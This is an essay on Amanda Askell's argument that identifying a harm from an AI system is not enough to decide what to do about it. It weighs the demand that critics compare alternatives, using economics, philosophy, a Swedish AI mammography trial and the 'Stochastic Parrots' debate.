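# Amanda Askell's "In AI ethics, 'bad' isn't good enough" and the demand for comparative criticism

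## What Askell's essay argues

"In AI ethics, 'bad' isn't good enough" is a short blog essay by the philosopher Amanda Askell. Ghost, which hosted her blog, dates it to 14 December 2020. Askell argues that showing an AI system does some harm is not enough to conclude that somebody ought to change, delay or withdraw it, because the harm is one consideration among several and the others may outweigh it. Some readers have also taken the essay to mean that anyone who condemns a system should show that something else would be better, but a person can accept Askell's argument without accepting this further demand.

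Askell is a moral philosopher who received her doctorate from New York University in 2018. She wrote the essay while at OpenAI, where she was a research scientist in ethics and policy, according to a Harvard profile, the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell*. In March 2021 she moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company. She is its head of personality alignment, according to Lawfare's *Amanda Askell*, and works on the character of its model, Claude. She also wrote most of the constitution that sets out Claude's values.

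### Reasons that count and reasons that decide

The argument depends on a distinction, common in moral philosophy but rare elsewhere, between *pro tanto* reasons and *all-things-considered* judgements. A pro tanto reason (Latin for "to that extent") counts for or against an action, but other reasons can outweigh it. An all-things-considered judgement weighs every relevant reason. Askell's example, which opens 7wData's partial repost of *In AI ethics, “bad” isn’t good enough*, is a dog that fears the vet. The fear is a pro tanto reason not to take the dog. The dog's health is a reason to take it, and if good health is worth one unpleasant experience, the owner has all-things-considered reason to go.

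A reason still matters when other reasons outweigh it. Even when an owner is right to take a dog to the vet, the dog is no less frightened, and its fear is still a reason to bring a treat or look for a gentler vet.

The idea goes back to W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who in *The Right and the Good* (1930) set out a handful of basic duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring others, which he called prima facie duties. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose has a prima facie duty to turn up, but if she passes a serious accident on the way and can help the victims, her actual duty is to stop. Ross had misgivings about the label because "prima facie" suggests an appearance that may prove false, and he meant something real. Shelly Kagan, who later became one of Askell's doctoral advisers, made the distinction explicit in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). In Kagan's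 usage, a prima facie reason only appears to be a reason and may not be one, while a pro tanto reason has real weight even when other reasons outweigh it.

When Askell describes biased decisions as a pro tanto harm, she means that the bias is actually bad, not that it merely looks bad. Whether the decisions are bad overall depends on other considerations.

An "all things considered" judgment need not be a sum of good and bad consequences. Ross weighed promises as well as outcomes, and he thought the duty not to harm people was more binding than the duty to do them good. Someone who agrees with him can accept everything in Askell's essay and still require a large benefit to justify a small injury.

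### From a harm to a verdict

Askell lists three possible harms of an AI system: biased decisions, heavy energy use in training, and toxic outputs. At the time, critics were raising all three about large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce text of their own. The May 2020 paper introducing OpenAI's model GPT-3, which Askell co-wrote with many others, also discusses bias and energy use.

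Askell writes that finding such a harm gives us a pro tanto reason to do something about it. We might fix the problem, analyse it further, delay the system's release or train later systems differently. She doesn't rank these responses, but applying her argument requires weighing their downsides, which differ a good deal. A week of further analysis has few downsides, so even a modest harm will usually justify it. A delay deprives people of the system's benefits in the meantime, so the same harm can fall far short of justifying one.

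On Askell's account, the finding doesn't establish whether anyone has done wrong, whether anything needs correcting, or whether the system should stay off the market. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others either. A developer who took every reasonable precaution may still have a fault to repair, and a fault that nobody knows how to repair may or may not be bad enough to rule out release.

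Askell observes that most things of any significance do some harm. This part of her case is a point about base rates, though she doesn't put it in those terms. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 95% of the systems worth deploying do some identifiable harm, and 99% of the systems not worth deploying do. Learning only that a system does some harm would then provide almost no information about whether it is worth deploying. Someone who started at even odds should raise the probability that it is not worth deploying from 50% to about 51%.

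However, the calculation covers only the fact that a harm exists. The harm's size and who suffers it may distinguish good systems from bad ones much more sharply, and a critic who reports those things gives real evidence about whether a system is good. Askell's wording allows for this, since she says that identifying a harm *often* doesn't give us much information about what to do.

### The painful stitches

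The rest of the argument is an example from medicine. Suppose an article describes in some detail the pain that patients feel from their stitches after an operation, but draws no conclusion from it. Surgeons could reduce the pain by no longer performing the operation, prescribing stronger painkillers, or making a shorter incision. But the patients need the operation for their long-term health, the stronger painkillers are addictive, and patients with shorter incisions have worse results. The patients who do best, by a wide margin, have longer incisions and fewer painkillers.

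Askell gives no numbers, so the scores below are invented to show how the parts of her argument combine. The zero point is arbitrary, and only the differences between rows are meaningful.

| Treatment (all scores invented) | Pain of the stitches | Health and addiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operation as it is now | −3 | +10 | +7 |
| No operation | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Stronger painkillers | −1 | +5 | +4 |
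| Shorter incision | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Longer incision, fewer painkillers | −5 | +14 | +9 |

Each of the three ways to reduce the pain lowers the total, and the treatment with the highest total is also the most painful.

The stitches example goes further than the dog example, which shows only that the dog's fear is worth accepting for the sake of the visit. With the stitches, the right change from current practice increases the harm, so even the modest-sounding response that somebody should do something about the pain would be bad advice.

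The example works because Askell stipulates the medical facts. A real surgeon would want to know why the patients with long incisions and few painkillers did so well. If doctors had been saving the strongest drugs for the sickest people, the comparison would prove very little. The stipulation is legitimate for her purpose, because the claim that a harm always calls for a remedy is universal, and one coherent counterexample refutes it. But the counterexample is no evidence about how many AI systems resemble the operation. A company with a biased hiring tool can't use the surgery example to declare the bias acceptable without showing how the tool and its alternatives compare on other outcomes.

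The scores also show that a report of harm can change which option scores highest without mentioning any alternative. Suppose the article established that the stitches hurt three times as much as surgeons had believed. The surgeons already knew the alternatives but had underestimated the pain. When the pain scores are tripled, the longer incision drops from +9 to −1, the current operation drops to +1, and stronger painkillers score highest at +2.

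Askell asserts without argument that biased decisions, energy use and toxic outputs are all pro tanto harms, meaning harms that other considerations can outweigh. If a critic accepts that label, it follows almost trivially that the harm can't decide the matter alone. But a critic might reject the label. Someone who believes that a court must never sentence people by race, whatever the benefits, will think that discovering such a practice does settle whether the court should stop, and the stitches example doesn't refute that view. The label is easy to accept for energy use, but whether it applies to some kinds of discrimination is what the two sides would be arguing about.

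Askell thinks it is useful to identify harms, and she doesn't claim that the systems on her list are fine. Of the possible conclusions (that someone acted wrongly, that something needs correcting, that the system should not be released), she writes: "Maybe none of those things are true. Maybe all of them are." Pro tanto harms, she says, "waggle their eyebrows suggestively while mouthing 'look over there'", a joke adapted from a caption about correlation and causation in Randall Munroe's web comic *xkcd*. A correlation doesn't prove a cause, but a scientist who ignored every correlation would find very few causes. A developer who ignored every report of harm would make a similar mistake.

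### The narrow claim and the demanding norm

All of this supports the *narrow claim* that a pro tanto harm alone does not show that a system is wrong to build or deploy, or that anyone must change it. Some readers find a stronger idea in the essay, a *demanding norm* that a critic who condemns a practice should show that some feasible alternative is better. An alternative is feasible if the people concerned could actually take it.

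The narrow claim is that one harm or benefit doesn't settle whether a system should be released, and it applies to developers as much as to critics. A developer who argues "This system helps doctors, so we may release it" makes the same mistake as a critic who argues from a single harm. The demanding norm places the burden of proof on critics, so they must supply the evidence and they lose the argument without it.

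A critic of software that advises judges on bail might consider its benefits as well as its harms, conclude that courts should not use it, and propose nothing in its place. She would not violate the narrow claim, because she didn't base her verdict on one harm. But she would not meet the demanding norm unless going without the software counts as an alternative and she has shown that courts would do better that way. The author of the article about stitches violates neither principle, because that article condemns nothing.

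In the surgery example, we learn that the pain is worth bearing only by comparing the treatments, so the verdict depends on the alternatives. This doesn't mean that the person who reported the pain has to supply them, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion. Surgeons might be much better placed to do that.

An early summary in a weekly newsletter, Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *AI Ethics #38* (2021), leans towards the stronger reading. It presents the essay as a call to evaluate the alternatives, their impacts and what will happen under the status quo, and praises the move from identifying problems to generating solutions. Its version of the surgery example is milder than Askell's. It treats the stitches as an acceptable short-term pain on the way to a better outcome, and concludes that people should recognise such harms and look for resources to mitigate them. In Askell's example,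 every available way of mitigating the pain was a mistake. The summary omits this detail, so it is an unreliable guide to how much Askell was asking of critics. We Count's *In AI Ethics, "Bad" Isn't Good Enough*, an entry in a Canadian inclusive-design project's catalogue, has one sentence on the essay. It keeps to the narrow claim that arguing that AI systems have harmful consequences is not yet arguing about what we should do.

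The surviving copies of the essay do not fully settle which summary is closer. 7wData reposted only part of it, ending at the line about the eyebrows. In that part, Askell tells readers what they may not conclude from a harm, but she never tells critics that they must offer something better. She may have asked for alternatives later in the essay, and the Montreal summary may reflect such a passage, though it quotes none. The original appeared on her personal website, and any answer would be in its remaining paragraphs. Ghost lists only the title and date, and the two posts in Reletter's *Amanda Askell's Substack* are about motivated reasoning and AI consciousness. On that evidence, Askell makes the narrow claim, and the demanding norm needs a separate argument.

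## The case for comparing alternatives before condemning a practice

The best-known argument for the demanding norm comes from economics. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that private firms would invest too little in invention, and concluded that the government or some other body not run for profit would have to pay for research. Harold Demsetz, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied in 1969 that this didn't follow. Arrow had examined private funding in detail and found it inadequate. He mentioned some problems with the alternative near the end of his paper, but they didn't change his conclusion. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic chapter from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, compares this to a skating judge who watches the first of two contestants and then gives the prize to the second.

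Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for Arrow's method of comparing an existing institution with an ideal and calling it inefficient if it falls short. He wanted economists to compare the institution with available alternatives instead. Some shortfalls aren't worth fixing. Miners leave iron ore in the ground when it costs too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. Other shortfalls would remain under any institution. Arrow thought private inventors were too afraid of risk, but Demsetz pointed out that officials are afraid of risk too, and that politicians are afraid of losing votes. Timidity alone is therefore no reason to switch from private to government funding of research.

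In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Demsetz accepts the use of an ideal as a standard, provided that one measures all the practical options against it. So a critic may say that a hiring tool falls short of perfect fairness, but she should hold human recruiters to the same standard.

People can easily misuse this argument to defend whatever already exists. Arrow complained that markets lacked certain contracts for sharing risk. Demsetz supposed, for the sake of argument, that these contracts would cost more to market than they were worth. The Fraser Institute chapter goes further and calls their absence "a market success". But the absence of a contract doesn't show that it would have cost too much. Somebody would have to measure the costs and benefits to find out, because defending the status quo requires comparing it with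 alternatives, just as condemning it does.

When applied to AI, the argument is that a critic who tells people to stop doing something is also recommending whatever they will do instead. If a hospital withdraws an AI diagnostic tool, its doctors go back to working without it, and they make mistakes too. Under the demanding norm, a critic who calls for withdrawing the tool should therefore also examine how well doctors do without it.

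### Ranking imperfect options

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made a similar case about justice. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) complains that political philosophers mostly ask what a perfectly just society would be like. The answer, he thinks, does little to help us rank two imperfect societies. He compares the United States at the time, when more than 40 million people lacked medical insurance, with the same country if only that problem were solved. Neither is perfectly just, but the second is clearly better. We don't need to know the ideal to see this, just as we don't need to know that Everest is the tallest mountain to compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley.

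Sen is more sceptical than Demsetz about using an ideal as a standard. Societies fall short in different respects, such as liberty and the distribution of wealth, and we can't learn how much each shortfall matters from a description of the perfect society. But Sen doesn't require a complete ranking, because we can often agree that one option is better than another without knowing which is best. This makes the demanding norm easier to meet, since a critic needs only one feasible option that is better than the current practice.

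In the preface to *The Idea of Justice*, Sen writes that people are moved by the existence of "clearly remediable injustices". An injustice is remediable only if something better is available. In his insurance example, Sen stipulates that the remedy makes nothing else worse. The painful stitches in Askell's example are a harm with no such remedy.

Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, objects that Sen's comparisons are so easy that nobody needs a theory to make them. We need principles to judge harder cases, such as whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some citizens is more unjust than one that leaves some destitute. She thinks a theory of the just society helps to supply those principles. A review in La Vie des idées adds that everyone agrees to measure the mountains in Sen's analogy by height, whereas people dispute the right measure of justice. These objections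 show that two people can compare the same options and still disagree. But critics need to compare options anyway, because we can't use even the right principles to rank options that nobody has described.

Some months before Askell's essay, the researchers Fazelpour and Lipton brought the complaint about ideals to AI ethics. They criticised work on algorithmic fairness for relying on ideals and neglecting actual injustices. In *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, Estrada (2020) builds on their criticism and follows the philosopher Charles Mills, who accused political theorists of studying idealised societies and neglecting actual oppression. Estrada thinks AI ethicists do the same when they spend their time "conjuring a thousand models of fairness and comparing their merits".

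Estrada wants researchers to study the actual conditions in which companies build and use AI, including racism, working conditions and capitalism itself, rather than compare real options. He also complains that they "rarely argue for prohibition outside of narrow contexts of use". This meets only half of Demsetz's standard, because even with a detailed account of what facial recognition does to people in a city, we wouldn't know how the police would behave without it. Still, Estrada is right that a comparison needs facts of this kind, and a fairness score may be a poor substitute for them.

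### How a new harm changes a ranking

Suppose a city can use one of two systems, A and B. It values A at 10 points and B at 9, and it uses A. Then a researcher discovers that A does 2 points of harm that nobody had counted.

| What the city learns | Value of A | Value of B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 9 | A |
| Only A does the harm | 8 | 9 | B |
| Both do the harm in full | 8 | 7 | A |
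| B does a quarter of the harm | 8 | 8.5 | B |

B becomes the better system if the newly found harm is more than 1 point worse in A than in B, because A originally led by 1 point. If the city has already compared the systems and knows that B doesn't cause this harm, it can tell from the researcher's report which is better, even if she has never heard of B.

Often the city won't know whether B shares the harm. If B shares it in full with probability *p* and otherwise not at all, B's expected value is 9 − 2*p*, and B is the better choice when *p* is below one half. Systems that learned from similar data may well have similar faults. If the city thinks there is an 80% chance that B shares this one, B's expected value is 7.4 and the city should keep A for now. But it should also test B for the harm, which usually takes much less work than re-evaluating both systems from the beginning.

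A third option may be to repair A. If a repair removes all the harm but subtracts half a point elsewhere, the repaired system is worth 9.5, more than either B or the original A. So a critic who shows that B is better than A has a good case against A as it stands, but hasn't shown that the city should buy B.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

Real decisions seldom come with a single score for each option, but researchers can still compare options directly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the final results of a randomised trial that compared two ways of reading mammograms from 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI software first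 estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The software also gave the radiologists advice.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, collects the trial's main figures.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
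| Share of women without cancer who got no false alarm | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers caught at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. Gommers and colleagues define interval cancers as those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. Screening with AI had 12% fewer of them, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was worse than standard practice by more than a set margin, and it wasn't.

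The AI group in the Swedish trial caught more cancers, and that result already accounts for any cancers that radiologists missed because the software misled them. Sánchez describes smaller experiments in which people reading scans did much worse when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. This is a pro tanto harm, and someone who knew only about those experiments might want to keep AI out of screening. A trial like the Swedish one could, however, fail to detect a slower harm. In one before-and-after study of colonoscopy, the rate at which doctors detected growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had got used to working with it.

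In the table, AI-supported screening caught 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up later as interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to begin with. Chance may explain part of the gap. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced until after the follow-up period, if ever. Finding a dangerous cancer years early could save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have harmed her exposes her to unnecessary treatment. The 80.5% figure can't distinguish these cases because both kinds of cancer raise it, and the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

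The Swedish trial compared only two ways of reading mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another, in which two radiologists read every image without seeing the AI's result and the software can send further cases to their joint review. An earlier study had found this better than conventional reading, though it doesn't save the radiologists any work. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* used old Danish mammograms to examine two more, AI reading alone and AI replacing the first of the two radiologists. The Swedish trial also didn't test a single radiologist without AI, which would cut the workload too, although in the Danish data the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers and the pair 73.9%. Because the trial's AI group got both the sorting of images and the advice, we can't tell how much either contributed.

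According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the investigators concluded that clinics may consider adopting the system. The comparison supports little more than that. It gives a health service good reason to prefer this use of AI to standard double reading, but someone who favours a third reader could accept every number in the table and still hold that view.

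### Two comparisons for energy and water

Defenders of AI also make comparisons when critics complain about its water use. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Andy Masley's calculation that American data centres, most of them serving the ordinary internet, consumed about 0.2% of the country's freshwater in 2023. Making one T-shirt takes as much water as 1.3 million chatbot prompts. Willison adds a claim that the beef and textile industries each use at least 90 times as much water as the data centres that run AI.

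These figures measure the size of the harm, which is especially useful to anyone who thought chatbots were a major cause of water shortages, or to a government deciding where to save water first. But a national percentage is little help in judging how a new data centre affects a dry town, and Masley himself thinks AI's water use might grow tenfold by 2030.

Comparing a chatbot's water use with the water needed to make a T-shirt is a fair reply to someone who has claimed that the chatbot's harm is enormous. The comparison doesn't justify the water use, though, because a person deciding whether to draft a letter with a chatbot isn't choosing between the chatbot and a T-shirt, and even a tiny harm isn't worth causing if it brings no benefit. The linguist Emily Bender describes comparisons with eating meat and flying as "whataboutism", which people use to brush off concerns about AI, and she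 is right to object when such comparisons are offered as a justification.

To answer Askell's question about what we should do all things considered, we have to compare AI with other ways of doing the same thing. Suppose a company wants to sort its customers' letters. A large model would use 10 units of electricity, and a small one would do the job equally well with 1 unit. The company should use the small model, even if 10 units is trivial compared with what the beef industry uses. But if the small model made so many mistakes that staff had to spend a week correcting them, the large model might be the better choice.

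It also matters which decision people are making. The harm on Askell's list, in the repost by 7wData, is the energy that a system uses in *training*. By the time a company is deciding whether to release a finished model, it has already used that energy. Releasing the model and withholding it share the harm equally, as A and B do in the third row of the table of invented values, so the harm can't favour withholding. It can be a reason to train the next model differently. (If profits from this release would pay for more training, the two options don't share the harm quite equally after all.)

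In *Against Vibes Part 2* (March 2026), William Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, tries to turn the common complaints about generative AI into complete arguments. He says he can't judge whether these arguments are valid when people don't state their ethical premises, so he states his own. He holds that we must not cause harm when we could do something harmless instead, that we can't weigh harms against benefits or against one another, and that when every available choice does harm, none of them is unethical.

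On these premises, most of the complaints fail to show that an individual must avoid using AI. Bowman argues that using electricity isn't harmful in itself, and that whether it causes emissions depends on how the power is generated. He separately considers the claim that AI both uses more electricity than the alternatives and gives worse results. This is the kind of comparison Demsetz would want, but Bowman rejects it because it implies that good enough results would excuse the damage to the climate.

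He accepts only the argument that we ought to deny the AI industry power because it uses its power to harm people. He doesn't think this rules out using a chatbot, since he believes investors rather than subscribers keep the industry going. That premise becomes less plausible as the industry's revenue grows, and in an addendum he finds it "pretty compelling" that usage data might help attract investment.

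Bowman supplies the step from harm to verdict that Askell found missing, with a rule that requires checking for a harmless alternative but no weighing of harms. But in Askell's surgery example every option hurts the patient, so the rule would give the surgeon no guidance, even though one treatment leaves patients much better off than the rest. It would give a health service no guidance about breast screening either, since both methods miss some cancers. Bowman accepts this and says he would rather admit ignorance than accept the paradoxes that come with adding up harms. Yet when he considers whether to allow AI in a particular setting, he advises against it if the output will probably cause harm "compared to an alternative".

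## The case against asking critics for a better alternative

Demsetz and Sen give good reasons why someone should compare the options before condemning a practice, but it doesn't follow that the critic must do so, or that a comparison can settle every moral complaint. Some writers have objected in print that weighing harms against benefits overrides rights and excuses harm, though they weren't answering Askell. The objections from divided labour, the burden of proof and uncertainty are reconstructions that draw on writing on related subjects.

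### Leaving the weighing to someone else

A researcher who is good at finding harms may know very little about benefits. A linguist can show that a model insults some of its users without knowing whether it helps doctors. If she had to investigate medicine before publishing, she might never publish, and anyone who later weighed the model's harms against its benefits would not know about the insults.

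In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks and marked each as observed or anticipated. They left beneficial uses to future research and didn't attempt a full ethical evaluation, which they write "must weigh both the potential benefits and risks". They also warn, as Askell does with a hypothetical surgical patient, that reducing one risk can aggravate another. For example, methods for reducing toxic language can make a model work worse for some social groups.

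Their catalogue, like the article about stitches, contains no condemnation, so it violates neither principle. But if the linguist adds that the company should withdraw its model, she has either weighed the benefits or assumed that they are small, and she can't reply that weighing them is somebody else's job. So the objection defeats only an exaggerated version of the demanding norm, which forbids even reporting a harm without proposing an alternative.

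Dividing the work also requires someone to study the benefits. Emily Bender defended a paper on the risks of language models by saying that it was particularly important to ask about the downsides "because the upsides are so obvious", according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). That is a sensible way to choose a research topic, because work on a neglected question usually teaches us more. But people can find a benefit obvious without having measured it. Companies have good reason to advertise what their models can do, and much less reason to find out whether a cheaper tool would do it as well. If nobody finds out, readers will weigh a careful list of 21 risks against a vague impression of usefulness, and they could easily judge the models too harshly or too favorably.

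### Who should have to prove what

A company can test whether its hiring tool beats human recruiters by giving both the same applications, but a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection letter. Developers usually have the data, the money and the system itself, so it seems perverse to make the applicant supply the comparison, and to keep using the tool if she can't.

Drug regulation already puts the burden of proof on manufacturers. Since 1962, American law has required them to produce substantial evidence that a new drug works before they sell it, and a patient who reports a side effect doesn't have to name a better drug. In testimony to the US Senate, Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist who once led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, asked for the milder requirement of some due diligence before anyone develops a system, including research to predict what it will be like.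 Belshaw, in *Everyone's a consequentialist until they get punched in the face*, directs the demand for alternatives at people who say that an AI system "works". He wants us to ask them what other options they considered and who bears the consequences of the system's mistakes.

If the developer bears the burden of proof, a critic can delay a release without proposing an alternative, just by pointing out that the evidence is missing. But if she claims that the release would make things worse, she needs some evidence for that claim.

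Putting the burden of proof on developers has a drawback, because it protects whatever people were doing before. No regulator asked human recruiters to prove that they were fair. If a hiring tool is fairer than they are, recruiters will keep turning away people the tool would have picked while its developer proves this. A developer that tests its own product also has an incentive to choose a flattering test, so outside researchers need access to the data regardless of who bears the burden. It seems right to ask for a lot of proof when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, and for much less from a tool that sorts holiday photos.

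Even with these qualifications, the objection seriously weakens the case for the demanding norm. It does not affect the narrow claim, because a developer who must prove that a system is worth releasing has to weigh all of its effects.

### Rights, and who bears the harm

In Askell's surgery example, the same patient suffers the stitches and gets well, and she presumably agreed to the operation. But AI systems often harm one person and benefit another. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

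Suppose a system gives 1,000 people 1 point of benefit each and takes 500 points from one other person, for a total of +500. If one patient received all of these gains and losses, she would have good reason to accept them. But here they fall on different people, and the total doesn't show that one person has lost a great deal and may never have had a say.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the Oxford philosopher Tasioulas (2022) objects to this kind of adding up. His target is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom he reads as holding that the right action is whatever best satisfies people's preferences overall. He says that view would make it fine to feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans enjoyed watching. Tasioulas also thinks that procedures matter as well as outcomes. With a robot judge, he thinks, something valuable between fellow citizens would be lost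 even if the sentences were less biased, whereas we may not care whether a person or a machine diagnoses a cancer so long as the diagnosis is accurate.

Comparison is still possible in these cases. Sparing the Christians was a feasible alternative, and a Roman critic could have shown in one sentence that it was better because it violated nobody's rights. We can also compare a robot judge with a human one and count the loss of reciprocity against the robot. The objection refutes the demanding norm only if "better" has to mean "higher total". The narrow claim concerns harms that other considerations can outweigh, so it doesn't cover a right that nothing can outweigh.

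Tasioulas also holds that some values are incommensurable, which is a bigger problem for the norm. He means that there may be no fact about which of two options is best overall, although some options are still clearly worse than others. Suppose a court uses software that treats like cases alike, the alternative is judges who can show mercy, and neither is better overall. A critic of the software can't meet the demanding norm, because the judges aren't better. But the court can't show that the software is better either, and the norm would let it keep the software just because the software was already in use.

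Some complaints don't depend on comparing options. In 1910 the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered the case of a steamship whose crew had kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm. The court agreed that this was prudent, but the ship's owners still had to pay the dock's owners $500 for the damage done when waves threw the ship against the dock. Likewise, a company that was right to release a system may owe an apology or compensation to the people it harmed, and they can demand it without showing that the company should have acted differently.

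Compensation can also change the comparison. If the points in the example stand for money, the 1,000 winners could together repay the loser's 500 and still be 500 ahead. Releasing the system and compensating her is then a feasible alternative to releasing it without compensation, so a critic who asks for compensation has met the demanding norm.

### When nobody can foresee the effects

In his 2000 paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a woman's life, not knowing that she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that we have no idea what most of our actions will eventually lead to. If he is right, a critic of large language models can't show that the world would be better without them, and it is unreasonable to ask her to.

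A critic who waits until the effects of a technology are clear enough for a full comparison may speak too late to matter. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what it will do, and that by the time they know, changing it has become expensive.

But this ignorance is just as much a problem for defenders. A company that can't foresee the overall effects of its model can't claim that they will be good. If neither side has enough evidence, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof, and uncertainty alone doesn't determine who that should be.

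Critics can also make smaller claims than Lenman's argument rules out. "If police use this software in districts that they already patrol heavily, it will send them back there" is a claim about one mechanism in one setting. We can check it without forecasting the next century. (We should be careful about checking it by counting victims afterwards. If developers respond to a warning by fixing their systems, a low count doesn't show that the warning was exaggerated.)

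Comparing the next steps is also much easier than comparing whole futures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and that nobody can withdraw it after a full release. Releasing it is worth 0 on average, the same as never releasing it. A small trial that subtracts 1 point but reveals the system's value is worth +4 on average, because half the time it leads to a release worth 10. So a person who doesn't know how the system will turn out can still say what to do next. Real trials are less informative than this one, especially about harms that take years to appear or that appear only once everybody uses the system.

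The objection therefore works against requiring critics to predict everything, but not against requiring them to compare a release with a trial or a delay. It also gives no reason to reject the narrow claim. If most of a system's effects are unknown, that is a reason not to treat the one known harm as the only effect.

### Comparison as an excuse

Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, has the least patience with weighing benefits against harms. In *AI and Asbestos* (2024), he writes that people excuse destructive technologies in two ways. They say that a good thing done elsewhere offsets the damage, usually without evidence that the good thing happens, or that the benefit is worth the damage. When governments considered banning asbestos, he says, the industry talked about cheaper car parts and cheaper water purification. Bjarnason thinks that people who admit AI's harms and keep using it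 are more dangerous than the true believers, because they sound reasonable and the harms are the same. He takes a typical blogger's remark about finding a few promising uses for AI, replaces "AI" with "asbestos", and observes that nothing in the remark prevents the harms.

However, the same substitution works with "anaesthetics", and anaesthetics can kill people too. To tell anaesthetics from asbestos, we need to know what each does and what we could use in its place. Asbestos looks terrible on that comparison, since it kills many people and manufacturers can make brake pads from other materials. The industry's campaigns were bad comparisons because they included the savings but left out the deaths and the substitutes.

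Bjarnason is right that the person who declares a harm "worth it" is often not the person who suffers it. Ghost lists a March 2021 post by Askell called "Self-Serving utilitarian arguments". The title suggests she knew people could abuse such reasoning, but it doesn't show what remedy she favoured. One remedy is to treat every verdict as temporary. If a chemist invents a painkiller that isn't addictive, the surgeon in her example can no longer justify the painful stitches by pointing to the old drugs.

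It also matters who asks for the comparison. In 2020 Google asked its researchers in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). A senior manager told researchers who had written a study on recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). A request to mention a technology's benefits may be fair, but a researcher can't easily judge that when the request comes from an employer who profits from the technology.

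A company can abuse the demanding norm by always asking for one more alternative and continuing to sell the product while the critic looks for one. This possibility counts against using the norm as a rule of debate, but it doesn't make either principle false.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is a good test of the demanding norm, because several readers accused it of listing harms without weighing them. On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that Google had forced her out after a conflict over a draft of the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said she had threatened to resign unless the company met certain conditions. Askell's essay appeared twelve days after the announcement. In the part that 7wData reposted, Askell mentions neither Gebru nor the paper, and the dates alone don't show that she was responding to it.

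Dean complained that recent work on making models more efficient and less biased was missing from the draft. If he was right, the omission matters even under the narrow claim, because a harm that engineers have already halved should count for half as much. But MIT Technology Review, which obtained the draft, found several such efforts mentioned in it, along with an argument that they weren't enough. Dean also wrote that highlighting risks without pointing out ways to mitigate them does little to help. This is close to the demanding norm, although he was asking for repairs, and under the norm critics must offer a better option, which might be to do without the system.

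Lissack (2021), in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, accused Bender and colleagues' paper of reciting harms "as if benefits did not matter". He was responding before all of its authors' names were public, and at least the published version doesn't fit his description. Bender and colleagues ask whether people would lose anything if the field stopped building ever larger models, and they consider automatic captions for deaf people, which depend on speech recognition. They reply that the largest models are mostly too slow for captioning and that there may be other ways to improve it. If large models turn out to be essential, Bender and colleagues suggest keeping them for speech recognition while using watermarks or regulation to limit the harm from machine-written text.

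"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also recommends alternatives. It asks researchers to assemble datasets small enough to document, and to hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. It also cites an estimate that, with one method of improving English-to-German translation, an extra 0.1 points of BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, cost about $150,000 in computing. It ends by asking researchers to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which Askell thinks somebody has to do.

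The paper satisfies the narrow claim but doesn't fully meet the demanding norm. It names alternatives without showing that they would work better, and in 2021 hardly anyone outside a few rich companies could have run the experiment to find out. The authors also doubted that beating language tests with ever larger models was bringing the field closer to real understanding. Large models have since become useful for far more than captions, and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* criticizes people for still using the paper's critique even where others have refuted the relevant claims. Anyone who had made a careful comparison in 2021 would have had to redo it several times since.

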